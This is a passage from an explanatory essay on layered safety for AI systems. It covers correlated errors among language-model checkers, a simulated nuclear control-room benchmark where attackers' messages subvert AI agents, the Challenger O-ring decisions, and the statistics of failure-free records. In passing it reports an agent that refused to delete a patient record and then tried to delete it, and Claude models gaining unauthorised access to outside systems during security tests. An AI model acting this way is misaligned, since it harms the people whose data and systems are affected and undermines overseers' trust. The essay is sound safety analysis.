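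AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. A developer who combined all three would have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair, because they share only the last weakness. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

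They also argue that a less reliable technique can be more useful than a better one if it fails in different circumstances. At the shop, for example, 4.4% of fraud remains after two layers. A third layer of the same kind reduces that to 3.7%. A layer that misses 30% of all fraud, but does no worse in Polish than in English, would reduce it to 1.3%.

Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. They record only whether a technique has a "non-negligible" chance of failing under a condition, so a small chance counts the same as a near certainty. Two techniques with the same weakness could still fail on different occasions. Some entries in their table are also doubtful. They treat iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion in their summary, but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which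 matter a great deal to a deployment like the shop's. A developer could use the table to choose which techniques to test together, but not to estimate a probability for a safety case.

### Different models, similar mistakes

The cheapest way to add a layer to an AI system is often to have a second language model check the first. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure.

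Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, most of whose questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

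Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two checkers that are both wrong should agree more often than if they had chosen at random. For a safety layer, however, the reason they are wrong together doesn't matter. The link with accuracy is more worrying, because a developer who buys better models may get fewer errors but more of them in common. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same trade-off in ordinary software, where debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse.

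Shared mistakes limit how accurate a vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The study attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but a vote also gives weaker models the same weight as the best one, so correlation may not account for all of the gap.

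These studies count how often models that are already wrong agree with each other. A safety case needs to know how often both checkers miss the same problem in the first place. Gorbett and colleagues measured something close to that, by counting how often two models both accepted the same false claim. They tested 15 models from five families on five datasets. If two checkers each accept a share p of false claims, both accept the same one at this rate:

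p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if they fail independently and one if they always fail together. The first two layers in the Polish example have a ρ of about 0.37.

Gorbett and colleagues mainly used probes, small classifiers that judge claims from a model's internal signals rather than its text. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. One reason is that these checkers were often wrong, so the p² term alone produced about half of their joint misses. Correlation matters more when checkers are accurate. If each checker missed 10% of false claims, the same fall in ρ would reduce joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, which is still three times what the product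 rule gives.

Calculating these figures for a live system requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this requirement by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models label both claims true, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. The method gives a minimum for shared error and cannot detect cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kohli, which found that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

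Programs written by AI show the same pattern as programs written by students. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages, from five agent tools and a range of models. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many pairs of programs from different tools failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was again in the geometry, where programs drew a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contained them.

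Ron and colleagues also tested voting with every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which they present as strong evidence for the method. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very unreliable program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting is good at correcting one program's unusual faults, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the voting programs share.

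Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a broader sample of 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised the share of correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and the proportion fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made much less difference than using different models.

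### Guardrails in a simulated control room

The calculations so far assume that each layer's miss rate stays the same whatever surrounds it. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests a case where this may not hold. It simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant and gives five AI agents, all running the same model, roles such as reactor operator and safety adviser. An attacker sends the agents messages and succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions. The simulator determines this from the state of the plant.

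Lee and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded with no guardrails and with all ten switched on, using two commercial models in four settings. Guardrails are checks that block or change unsafe actions. The ten include a second approval for important actions and a lock on changes to procedures.

| Setting | Attack success on GPT-5.4-mini, without and with guardrails | Attack success on Claude Haiku 4.5, without and with guardrails |
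|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, adviser on | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal operation, adviser off | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Accident under way, adviser on | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Accident under way, adviser off | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

In the first setting, the guardrails cut attack success by 16.7 percentage points on GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 9.8 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether guardrails raise or lower attack success depends on the model, not the setting. Their results do not fully fit this conclusion, since the guardrails raised attack success on GPT-5.4-mini in one setting and lowered it on Claude Haiku 4.5 in another.

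Each percentage comes from a single run of about 72 sessions. The 9.8-point rise, from 24 successful attacks to 31, could easily be chance. The 16.7-point fall, from 13 to one, is much harder to explain that way. Averaged over the four settings, the guardrails lowered attack success by 6.9 points on GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 2.1 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. This is reasonable evidence that the guardrails helped one model more than the other, but weak evidence that they harmed either.

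Results for the safety adviser suggest why a layer's value might depend on the model. With all the guardrails on in normal operation, adding the adviser reduced attack success on GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4%, but on Claude Haiku 4.5 attack success rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. The adviser ran on the same model as the operators it advised, and the Claude Haiku 4.5 version approved many requests that the GPT-5.4-mini version vetoed. Lee and colleagues write that guardrails "cannot be certified independently of the model they wrap". If the clothing shop changed its AI model, it would therefore need to test its safeguards again, even if they were unchanged.

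The same study's results on using different models are more encouraging. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, each of which failed in 8.7% to 12.1% of the sessions. Fifty attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. The researchers report that the models' failures barely overlapped, and calculate that a panel in which any model could veto an action would have stopped every attack.

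No attack defeated all four models, but we would expect that if they failed independently, since multiplying their failure rates gives about 0.02 sessions out of 149. Thirteen attacks defeated two or more models, compared with about nine expected under independence. The four models therefore failed almost independently, which is much better than the studies of shared errors would suggest. But the recorded attacks could not adapt to the model they faced. In the main runs, where the attacker generated new messages against each model, attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the replay, the success rates were 11.4% and 8.7%, although the two sets of sessions were not identical.

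Lee and colleagues call the panel's perfect score an upper bound, because a real attacker could study the panel and a real panel would have to settle disagreements in time. Their attack figures also leave out the risk that, in an emergency, a single member's veto might block the action that the plant needs.

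## How unsafe practice comes to seem normal

A miss rate measures how well a layer works at a given time, but it does not explain why people who rely on the layer would let it get worse, as the clothing shop's staff did when they muted an alert that went off every day. Diane Vaughan offered an explanation of this kind of decline in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

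Vaughan's term "the normalisation of deviance" means a group's slow acceptance of departures from its own standard. "Deviance" here is a sociologist's word for breaking a norm and does not imply bad intentions. Most of the people she studied thought they were being careful.

### Damage to the seals

Two solid-fuel booster rockets helped to lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster in sections, which workers joined at the launch site. Each of these joints, called field joints, had two rubber O-rings, about 0.28 inches thick, to keep hot gas in, and putty to shield the rings from the heat. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. Any burning of the rings was therefore a departure from the design.

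The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 test, when engineers filled a booster case with pressurised water and found that the two sides of a joint bent apart, although the design assumed they would press together. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol did not think the bending would cause significant problems, and the basic design did not change.

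By December 1982, Marshall's managers had concluded from further tests that the second ring might not seal once pressure built up. They reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, the label for a part with no back-up whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a back-up, so in March 1983 officials approved a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting a safety requirement. Glynn Lunney, who was involved in the approval, later testified that he had assumed the second ring would still work most of the time.

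### A cycle of five steps

Vaughan found that NASA and Thiokol repeated the same five steps: a sign of danger, formal recognition of the risk, a review of the evidence, acceptance of the damage, and another launch. Flight 41-B, in February 1984, is a clear example.

When engineers took the recovered boosters apart, they found that hot gas had burned O-rings in two joints. The charred patch in the field joint was about an inch long and up to 0.05 inches deep. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall gave it a tracking number. Thiokol then calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed under high pressure. On 30 March, NASA headquarters approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Flight 41-C took off a week later and came back with another eroded ring.

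The review was real engineering, with a calculation and a test. But it raised the limit from zero to 0.090 inches, and the margin between the worst predicted damage and the damage a ring had survived was only about 5%. Engineers could now compare new damage with that limit and with earlier flights instead of with the original design.

The cycle continued in 1985 with more serious damage.

| Step | After flight 51-C, January 1985 | After flight 51-B, April 1985 |
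|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger | Hot gas got past the first ring in a field joint, and a second ring showed heat damage | The first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the second lost 0.032 |
| Formal recognition | Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked for a history of all the damage | Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which should stop flights until someone resolves the problem or justifies flying |
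| Review | Thiokol produced its most detailed analysis so far and named cold as a factor | Engineers concluded that a weak leak test had missed a faulty seal |
| Acceptance | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" | Mulloy waived the constraint for every later flight |
| Next flight | 51-D, April 1985 | 51-F, July 1985 |

The damage on 51-B was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Mulloy explained that the calculation applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this ring had never sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, argued to him that a failed analysis of the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joint too.

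The remedy was to test the nozzle joints for leaks at a higher air pressure, but this check on one layer of defence weakened the layer in front of it. Both Thiokol and NASA knew that the air blew holes in the putty and that hot gas then shot through the holes onto the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in a nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% to 88%.

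In a chapter for NASA (2006), Vaughan explains why people who saw all this were not more alarmed. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage might follow one with more, which suggested that a fix had worked. Others were weak, because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. For example, Thiokol attributed part of the damage on 51-C to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the signals became routine, as the clothing shop's daily alert had, and damage on nearly every flight seemed to show that the boosters were behaving as expected.

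### Three causes

Vaughan argues that three causes combined, and that none would have been enough alone. The first is the work group's own standards. The engineers and managers responsible for the boosters had to decide, flight after flight, what damage was acceptable. Each decision became a precedent for the next, and each successful flight seemed to confirm that they had decided correctly. Even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the final launch, had thought the shuttle could fly in ordinary weather. He told the commission that one test result was his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances".

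The second cause is what Vaughan calls the culture of production. The White House and Congress had given NASA too little money for its ambitions, and NASA had to meet its schedule to secure its funding. She argues that demands for efficiency, deadlines and obedience to procedure changed an organisation that had once put engineering first. NASA stopped flights for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but would not delay the schedule to investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Following the procedures also reassured people that they had done everything necessary.

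The third cause is structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and the reporting lines keep safety information from those who could act on it, without anyone hiding it. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, from the contractor up to headquarters. Senior managers could not repeat the engineers' work, so they depended on what reached them from below. After 51-C, an 18-page briefing that discussed cold became a single page at headquarters, with no mention of temperature. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from the level below headquarters, testified that Marshall no longer classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Erosion therefore did not appear in the anomaly reports his office received.

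The safety staff could not make up for this. They depended on NASA's managers for money and authority, and on the project engineers for information. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the crucial meeting the night before the launch.

### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time on 28 January. On the coldest previous flight, 51-C, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to spring into the gap when the joint opened. They had tested this in 1985 by compressing rings between metal plates and moving the plates apart. A ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

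In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. Someone pointed out that hot gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left far more soot, but he had no data to quantify the danger.

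Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. The senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

Normally, Thiokol had to convince NASA that a launch was safe. That night, as Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, the engineers had to show "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund said he noticed the change only several days later. He and his colleagues had tried to find a way to prove that the booster would fail, and could not.

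Nobody had flown below 53°F. That lack of evidence would usually have been a reason to wait, but because the burden of proof had been reversed, it meant that the engineers had not made their case.

The participants could have made a stronger case with records they already had. They compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage, and found damage at both ends of the range. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found that the O-rings had suffered damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below.

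Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

### Conformity or a gamble

Vaughan's most disputed claim is that the launch resulted from people following the rules. The reviews took place, the right officials signed the waivers, and the telephone conference followed the usual procedures, including a demand for quantitative evidence. In her view, those procedures suited ordinary problems but not an unprecedented one, where an experienced engineer's worry deserved more weight even without numbers to support it.

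The rival explanation is that managers knew the danger and took a chance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers break safety norms when they expect to gain more than they lose. The Rogers Commission leaned towards a version of it. The physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, compared the flights to Russian roulette, and the commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice "in order to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, answers that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because analysis and successful flights had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly.

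Several facts support her. The acceptance of damage was open, documented and supported by calculations, which would be unusual if people were trying to hide a gamble. NASA also grounded the shuttle for dangers it recognised. Deliberately weighing the risks would have favoured delay, since waiting for warmer weather would have done far less harm than losing a shuttle and its crew.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with her account, because it shows that the damage had not come to seem normal to everyone. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol in writing that a failed field joint could cause "loss of human life". His colleague Robert Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until it fixed the seals. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, Ebeling answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

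Marshall did not follow all the rules, either. NASA required it to report launch constraints to the level above, and it did not report this one. Aldrich testified that critical problems generally had to be reported to him, but he thought Marshall's managers had not considered Thiokol's objections significant enough to report. This suggests a limit to what "following the rules" can show, because people who no longer regard a problem as critical can leave it unreported and still believe they have complied with a rule to report critical problems.

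Vaughan's explanation is stronger than the gambling explanation for the years of accepted damage, when many people reached the same conclusion in documents that others could check. It is weaker for the half-hour in which four Thiokol managers overruled their engineers. Commercial pressure may have mattered more then, although Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. An organisation that accepts only the gambling explanation might replace its managers but leave their successors with the same precedents, schedule and reporting lines.

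### Related ideas

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a similar movement in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation working inside three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or has an accident. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from overload, so practice tends to move towards an accident. One of his examples was the Herald of Free Enterprise, the ferry that sailed with its bow doors open. Different people made sensible local decisions about the ship, the port, the cargo and the timetable, and none could see how those decisions combined. Vaughan's account complements this model by explaining why people who examine the evidence of such movement may still approve it.

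In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, examined how two American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He called the cause practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. The fighter pilots expected to be the first aircraft into the zone that day, as the written orders specified. The helicopter crews routinely entered before the fighters and had their identification equipment set to a code meant for flights outside the zone. Each unit's habits worked until the fighters encountered the helicopters. Unlike in the Challenger case, no group had reviewed and accepted the combined practice, because no group knew all of it.

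The idea of drift in Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) is broader than either. Barkett and colleagues summarise it as a gradual movement towards the edge of safe operation under competitive pressure, in which each small adaptation makes the next easier to justify. One of Dekker's cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out. The maker originally recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours, but over the decades the interval grew in steps to about 2,550 hours, with official approval. An organisation can drift while meeting every current standard, because the standards drift too. NASA's booster joint, by contrast, never met the requirement for a back-up, so officials had to waive that requirement.

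Plain rule-breaking differs from normalisation because the person still recognises the rule. If a clerk at the clothing shop secretly refunds a friend for a coat the friend has kept, the secrecy shows that the clerk knows it is wrong. Muting the fraud alert with the manager's knowledge is closer to normalisation, and closer still if a new clerk learns that muting it is part of opening the shop. A shortcut can start as a violation and become normal later.

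Justified learning from experience is the hardest case to distinguish from the erosion of safety norms, since organisations should relax a rule that turns out to be stricter than necessary. Suppose the shop had checked 5,000 refunds between £200 and £500 by hand before raising its approval limit from £200 to £500, found almost no fraud, and decided in advance what rate of fraud would make it lower the limit again. This would count as learning because the evidence could have led to a different decision, even though the limit and the amount of human checking would end up the same as they did after the Christmas rush.

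By that test, NASA's decision after flight 41-B is arguably defensible, since Thiokol had made a prediction and tested it. The decision after 51-B is much harder to defend, because the damage far exceeded the prediction and flights continued while the engineers looked for a solution.

Model drift is a fall in a model's accuracy when the data it receives come to differ from the data it learned from. For example, the shop's filter may catch less fraud because more customers now write in Polish. This is different from the erosion of safety norms, because it can happen while the staff's standards remain unchanged.

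Safety drift can happen within a single session of an AI agent's work. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven models, including the now old GPT-4o, four tasks of up to ten turns each. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". One agent refused and called the request unethical, then repeatedly read the database and finally tried to run code that would delete the record. The agent's actions contradicted its refusal within minutes, but no group had revised a standard. An organisation could still come to treat such drift as normal if its staff saw these sessions every week and stopped reporting them.

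### Hindsight and evidence

Readers today know that the O-rings failed, so each decision about them looks reckless. Vaughan warns against this hindsight in her NASA chapter and asks how the problem looked at the time, when many parts of the shuttle showed anomalies on every mission. A critic could still object that investigators call a practice "deviant" only after someone has died from it.

For Challenger, that objection is only partly right. The standard and each departure from it were in writing before the accident. In 1985 an auditor could have compared the documents and seen that the accepted damage had gone from none to 0.090 inches, and that flights had continued after a loss of 0.171 inches. According to the Rogers Commission, a briefing at headquarters that August was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. The auditor could have recognised normalisation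 from these records without knowing whether the next flight would fail.

This also suggests what evidence would count against the concept. Vaughan's account of Challenger would be undermined if private records showed that the managers expected the seals to fail, or had deliberately kept the danger from headquarters. A claim of normalisation elsewhere would fail if the group had never held the stricter standard, or if it had tightened its limits whenever the evidence went against them. The wider theory, that normalisation makes accidents more likely, would be weakened if organisations that accepted such departures had no more accidents than similar organisations that did not. Without tests like these, people could call any accident that followed a change in practice a case of normalisation.

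Researchers studying the concept have not yet made that comparison. For the largest synthesis so far, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023), Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for the term and related phrases such as "risk normalization". They found 147 papers and kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries, leaving out papers that discussed only the shuttle disasters. They coded the relevant passages and grouped them into seven themes.

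Four of the themes are organisational: production pressure, leadership, culture, and the design of procedures and workplaces. The others are the normalisation of risk, a lack of negative consequences, and whether anyone responds to early warnings. Sedlar and colleagues connect all these themes in a loop, in which organisational pressures encourage people to tolerate risk and depart from procedure. If nothing bad happens and nobody responds to a near miss, the departure becomes the new starting point.

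Experienced pilots reported growing used to flying in bad weather and took more risks than novices. Train drivers gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that they could keep trains moving. According to several papers, a new protective measure can encourage shortcuts, because people treat it as a solution instead of a back-up.

The review gives better evidence of how people use the concept than of whether it is true. It classifies 13 of its 33 papers as conceptual articles, and most of the rest are case studies, analyses of incidents or small interview studies. Fourteen come from healthcare and only one from nuclear power. Sedlar and colleagues did not use a quality assessment tool because they judged such tools unsuited to conceptual papers and case studies. They also searched for papers by the name of the concept, so the papers they found were likely to report it. Barkett and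 colleagues cite the review as "consistent evidence" of the same dynamics in every industry examined, which is more than its design can support. They are more careful about their own case studies, which they say "establish how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

The review also stretches the concept. Sedlar and colleagues define it as a gradual desensitisation to risk, and their examples include individual firefighters who skip safety checks. Vaughan's engineers analysed the damage, argued about it and reached a shared conclusion that was wrong, so desensitisation alone does not explain their mistake. The difference affects the remedy, because a reminder to stay alert might help a complacent firefighter but would have done little for a group that had a calculation to support its conclusion.

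A study described in the review, by Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley (2013), comes closer to a measurement. It tracked the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions before and after the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Early missions produced many more reports than the missions leading up to the disasters. The researchers think NASA had probably come to accept the anomalies rather than fixed them. A falling count fits either explanation, so an assessor who sees one needs to inspect the equipment as well as the reports, to check whether damage that people used to report is still there and has come to be accepted.

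## What a record without accidents proves

After each damaged O-ring, NASA could point to a growing number of flights that had returned safely. The clothing shop could similarly argue that its refund agent is safe because it has worked so far. A run of successes is evidence of safety, and simple statistics can show how strong that evidence is, provided that the future resembles the past.

### The rule of three

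Suppose a system has the same probability of failure, p, on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the solution is close to 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n.

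The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. The rule gives a bound of 12.5%, and the exact equation gives 11.7%, so the record could not rule out a disaster every eight or nine flights. It also did little to distinguish between lower risks. A shuttle with a one in 25 chance of disaster on each flight would complete 24 flights safely 38% of the time, and one with a one in 100 chance would do so 79% of the time.

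Longer records are more informative, but often less informative than they seem. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests without sending a customer's address to a stranger. The upper bound on the leak rate is then 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. At 4,000 requests a day, the agent would handle that many requests in two and a half days, and a leak rate at the upper bound would still mean more than one leak a day.

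The true rate is probably lower than the bound. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate how long a clean run is likely to continue. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and watches a system run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 90 days without a failure, the shop would have an even chance of another 90. The same starting assumption also gives an upper bound of 3/t₀, so frequentist and Bayesian methods can both lead to the rule of three.

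### Four premises

The formula is easy to misuse. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote the guidance in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* partly because assessors kept meeting developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and draw a conclusion. The numbers support a conclusion only if the system and conditions stay the same, the trials are independent and somebody would notice every failure.

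The first premise fails when the model is replaced, because the new model has no record of its own. Some confidence might carry over from the old model, but Littlewood and Strigini say this would require a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and in 1993 they knew of none. Even a repair raises the problem, since a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time again.

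Ladkin and Littlewood say that future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that stops it from doing its critical job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, but that combination does not appear in the maker's operating records. If a buyer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail in a way that nobody could predict from the records, even though the inputs differ in only this respect. An insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continually. A prompt injection exploits a language model in a similar way, with wording that may not appear in any of 10,000 ordinary emails.

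Conditions can also matter without anyone knowing it. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

Giving an agent new permissions changes the conditions it works under, even if the emails it handles stay the same. If the agent only drafts refunds and a clerk approves them, 10,000 drafts without a loss are a record of the agent and the clerk together. If the shop then lets the agent pay refunds on its own, the shop has no record of how the agent performs without the clerk.

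Trials are independent only if nothing carries over from one run to the next. The refund agent comes close to this because it keeps no memory between customers. If an agent stores notes, an instruction that a fraudster plants on Monday could affect every customer on Tuesday. An attacker who uses the result of one attempt to plan the next also breaks independence, even if the agent keeps no memory.

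The last premise, that somebody would notice every failure, can be wrong even at a company that examines its records closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three of the incidents in July. The search had missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

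The rule of three can be adjusted for missed failures. If people would notice only a share d of them, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). If the shop's staff would learn of only one leaked address in ten, 10,000 requests with no known leak are consistent with up to twelve leaks a day, rather than about one.

### Failures too rare to test for

The bound also shows how much testing is needed to support a claim. Ladkin and Littlewood's figures follow the rule of three, and the last column applies that rule to the shop.

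| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence | Clean runs needed for 99% confidence | Time to reach 95% at 4,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 18 hours |
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | About a week |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | About two years |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | About 2,000 years |

Running many copies of a system at once is of limited help when the failure rate is extremely low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait for a single failure would be 114 years.

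Engineers had hoped to save time by projecting how quickly a program improves as they remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The best of the six programs would need 45,000 years.

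Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that seldom cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults matter collectively because there can be so many of them.

Unlike a flight computer, an AI agent can process inputs much faster in a test than it receives them in use. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates for systems like this. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent overnight, so a million simulated refunds may be feasible. But somebody still has to decide whether each result was right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than the run. The simulated customers also have to resemble real ones, including the dishonest ones.

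Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the system around complex software so that the software doesn't need such a low failure rate. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection. The shop's cap on refunds serves the same purpose.

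### What other evidence adds

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics combines prior beliefs with observations, so knowledge of the system's design can add to the confidence a short record provides. But Littlewood and Strigini show that much of the final confidence may come from the initial belief. An assessor who tests a system for only a thousand hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million only if they essentially believed that at the outset.

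A developer's past successes give only limited support for believing that its next model will be satisfactory. If a method has produced n satisfactory products out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will be satisfactory at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five satisfactory models, the sixth would still have a one in seven chance of being unsatisfactory. The formula assumes that every product is equally likely to succeed, which is optimistic if each model is more capable than the last.

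Developers use this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment, meaning undetected goals or habits that the developers did not intend, is very unlikely in the company's models. Experience with earlier models is one of four supporting claims. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make earlier models a poor guide.

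A more cautious method is to use only the part of a prior belief that the assessor can defend. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work by Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) that combines an operating record with evidence that a program contains no faults at all. A simplified calculation shows why this can help. Let P₀ be the assessor's confidence that a component is faultless, and let x be the chance that a faulty one would survive n trials. After n successes, the chance of n more is:

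(P₀ + (1 − P₀)x²) / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)x)

The assessor does not know x, so assumes the value that makes another clean run of the same length least likely. The chance of that run is then at least 83% if P₀ is 50%, and at least 97% if P₀ is 90%. The ignorant observer could claim only 50%. The worst case is fairly mild because a very unreliable component would probably have failed already, and a very reliable one will probably not fail soon.

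This method suits the shop's payment tool, which contains a few lines of code that an engineer can inspect and test at its limits. It helps little with the language model, since nobody has reason to believe the model never makes a mistake. Prior evidence therefore adds most to the simple layers, and the shop should base its strongest claims on them.

### Why a lucky escape feels like success

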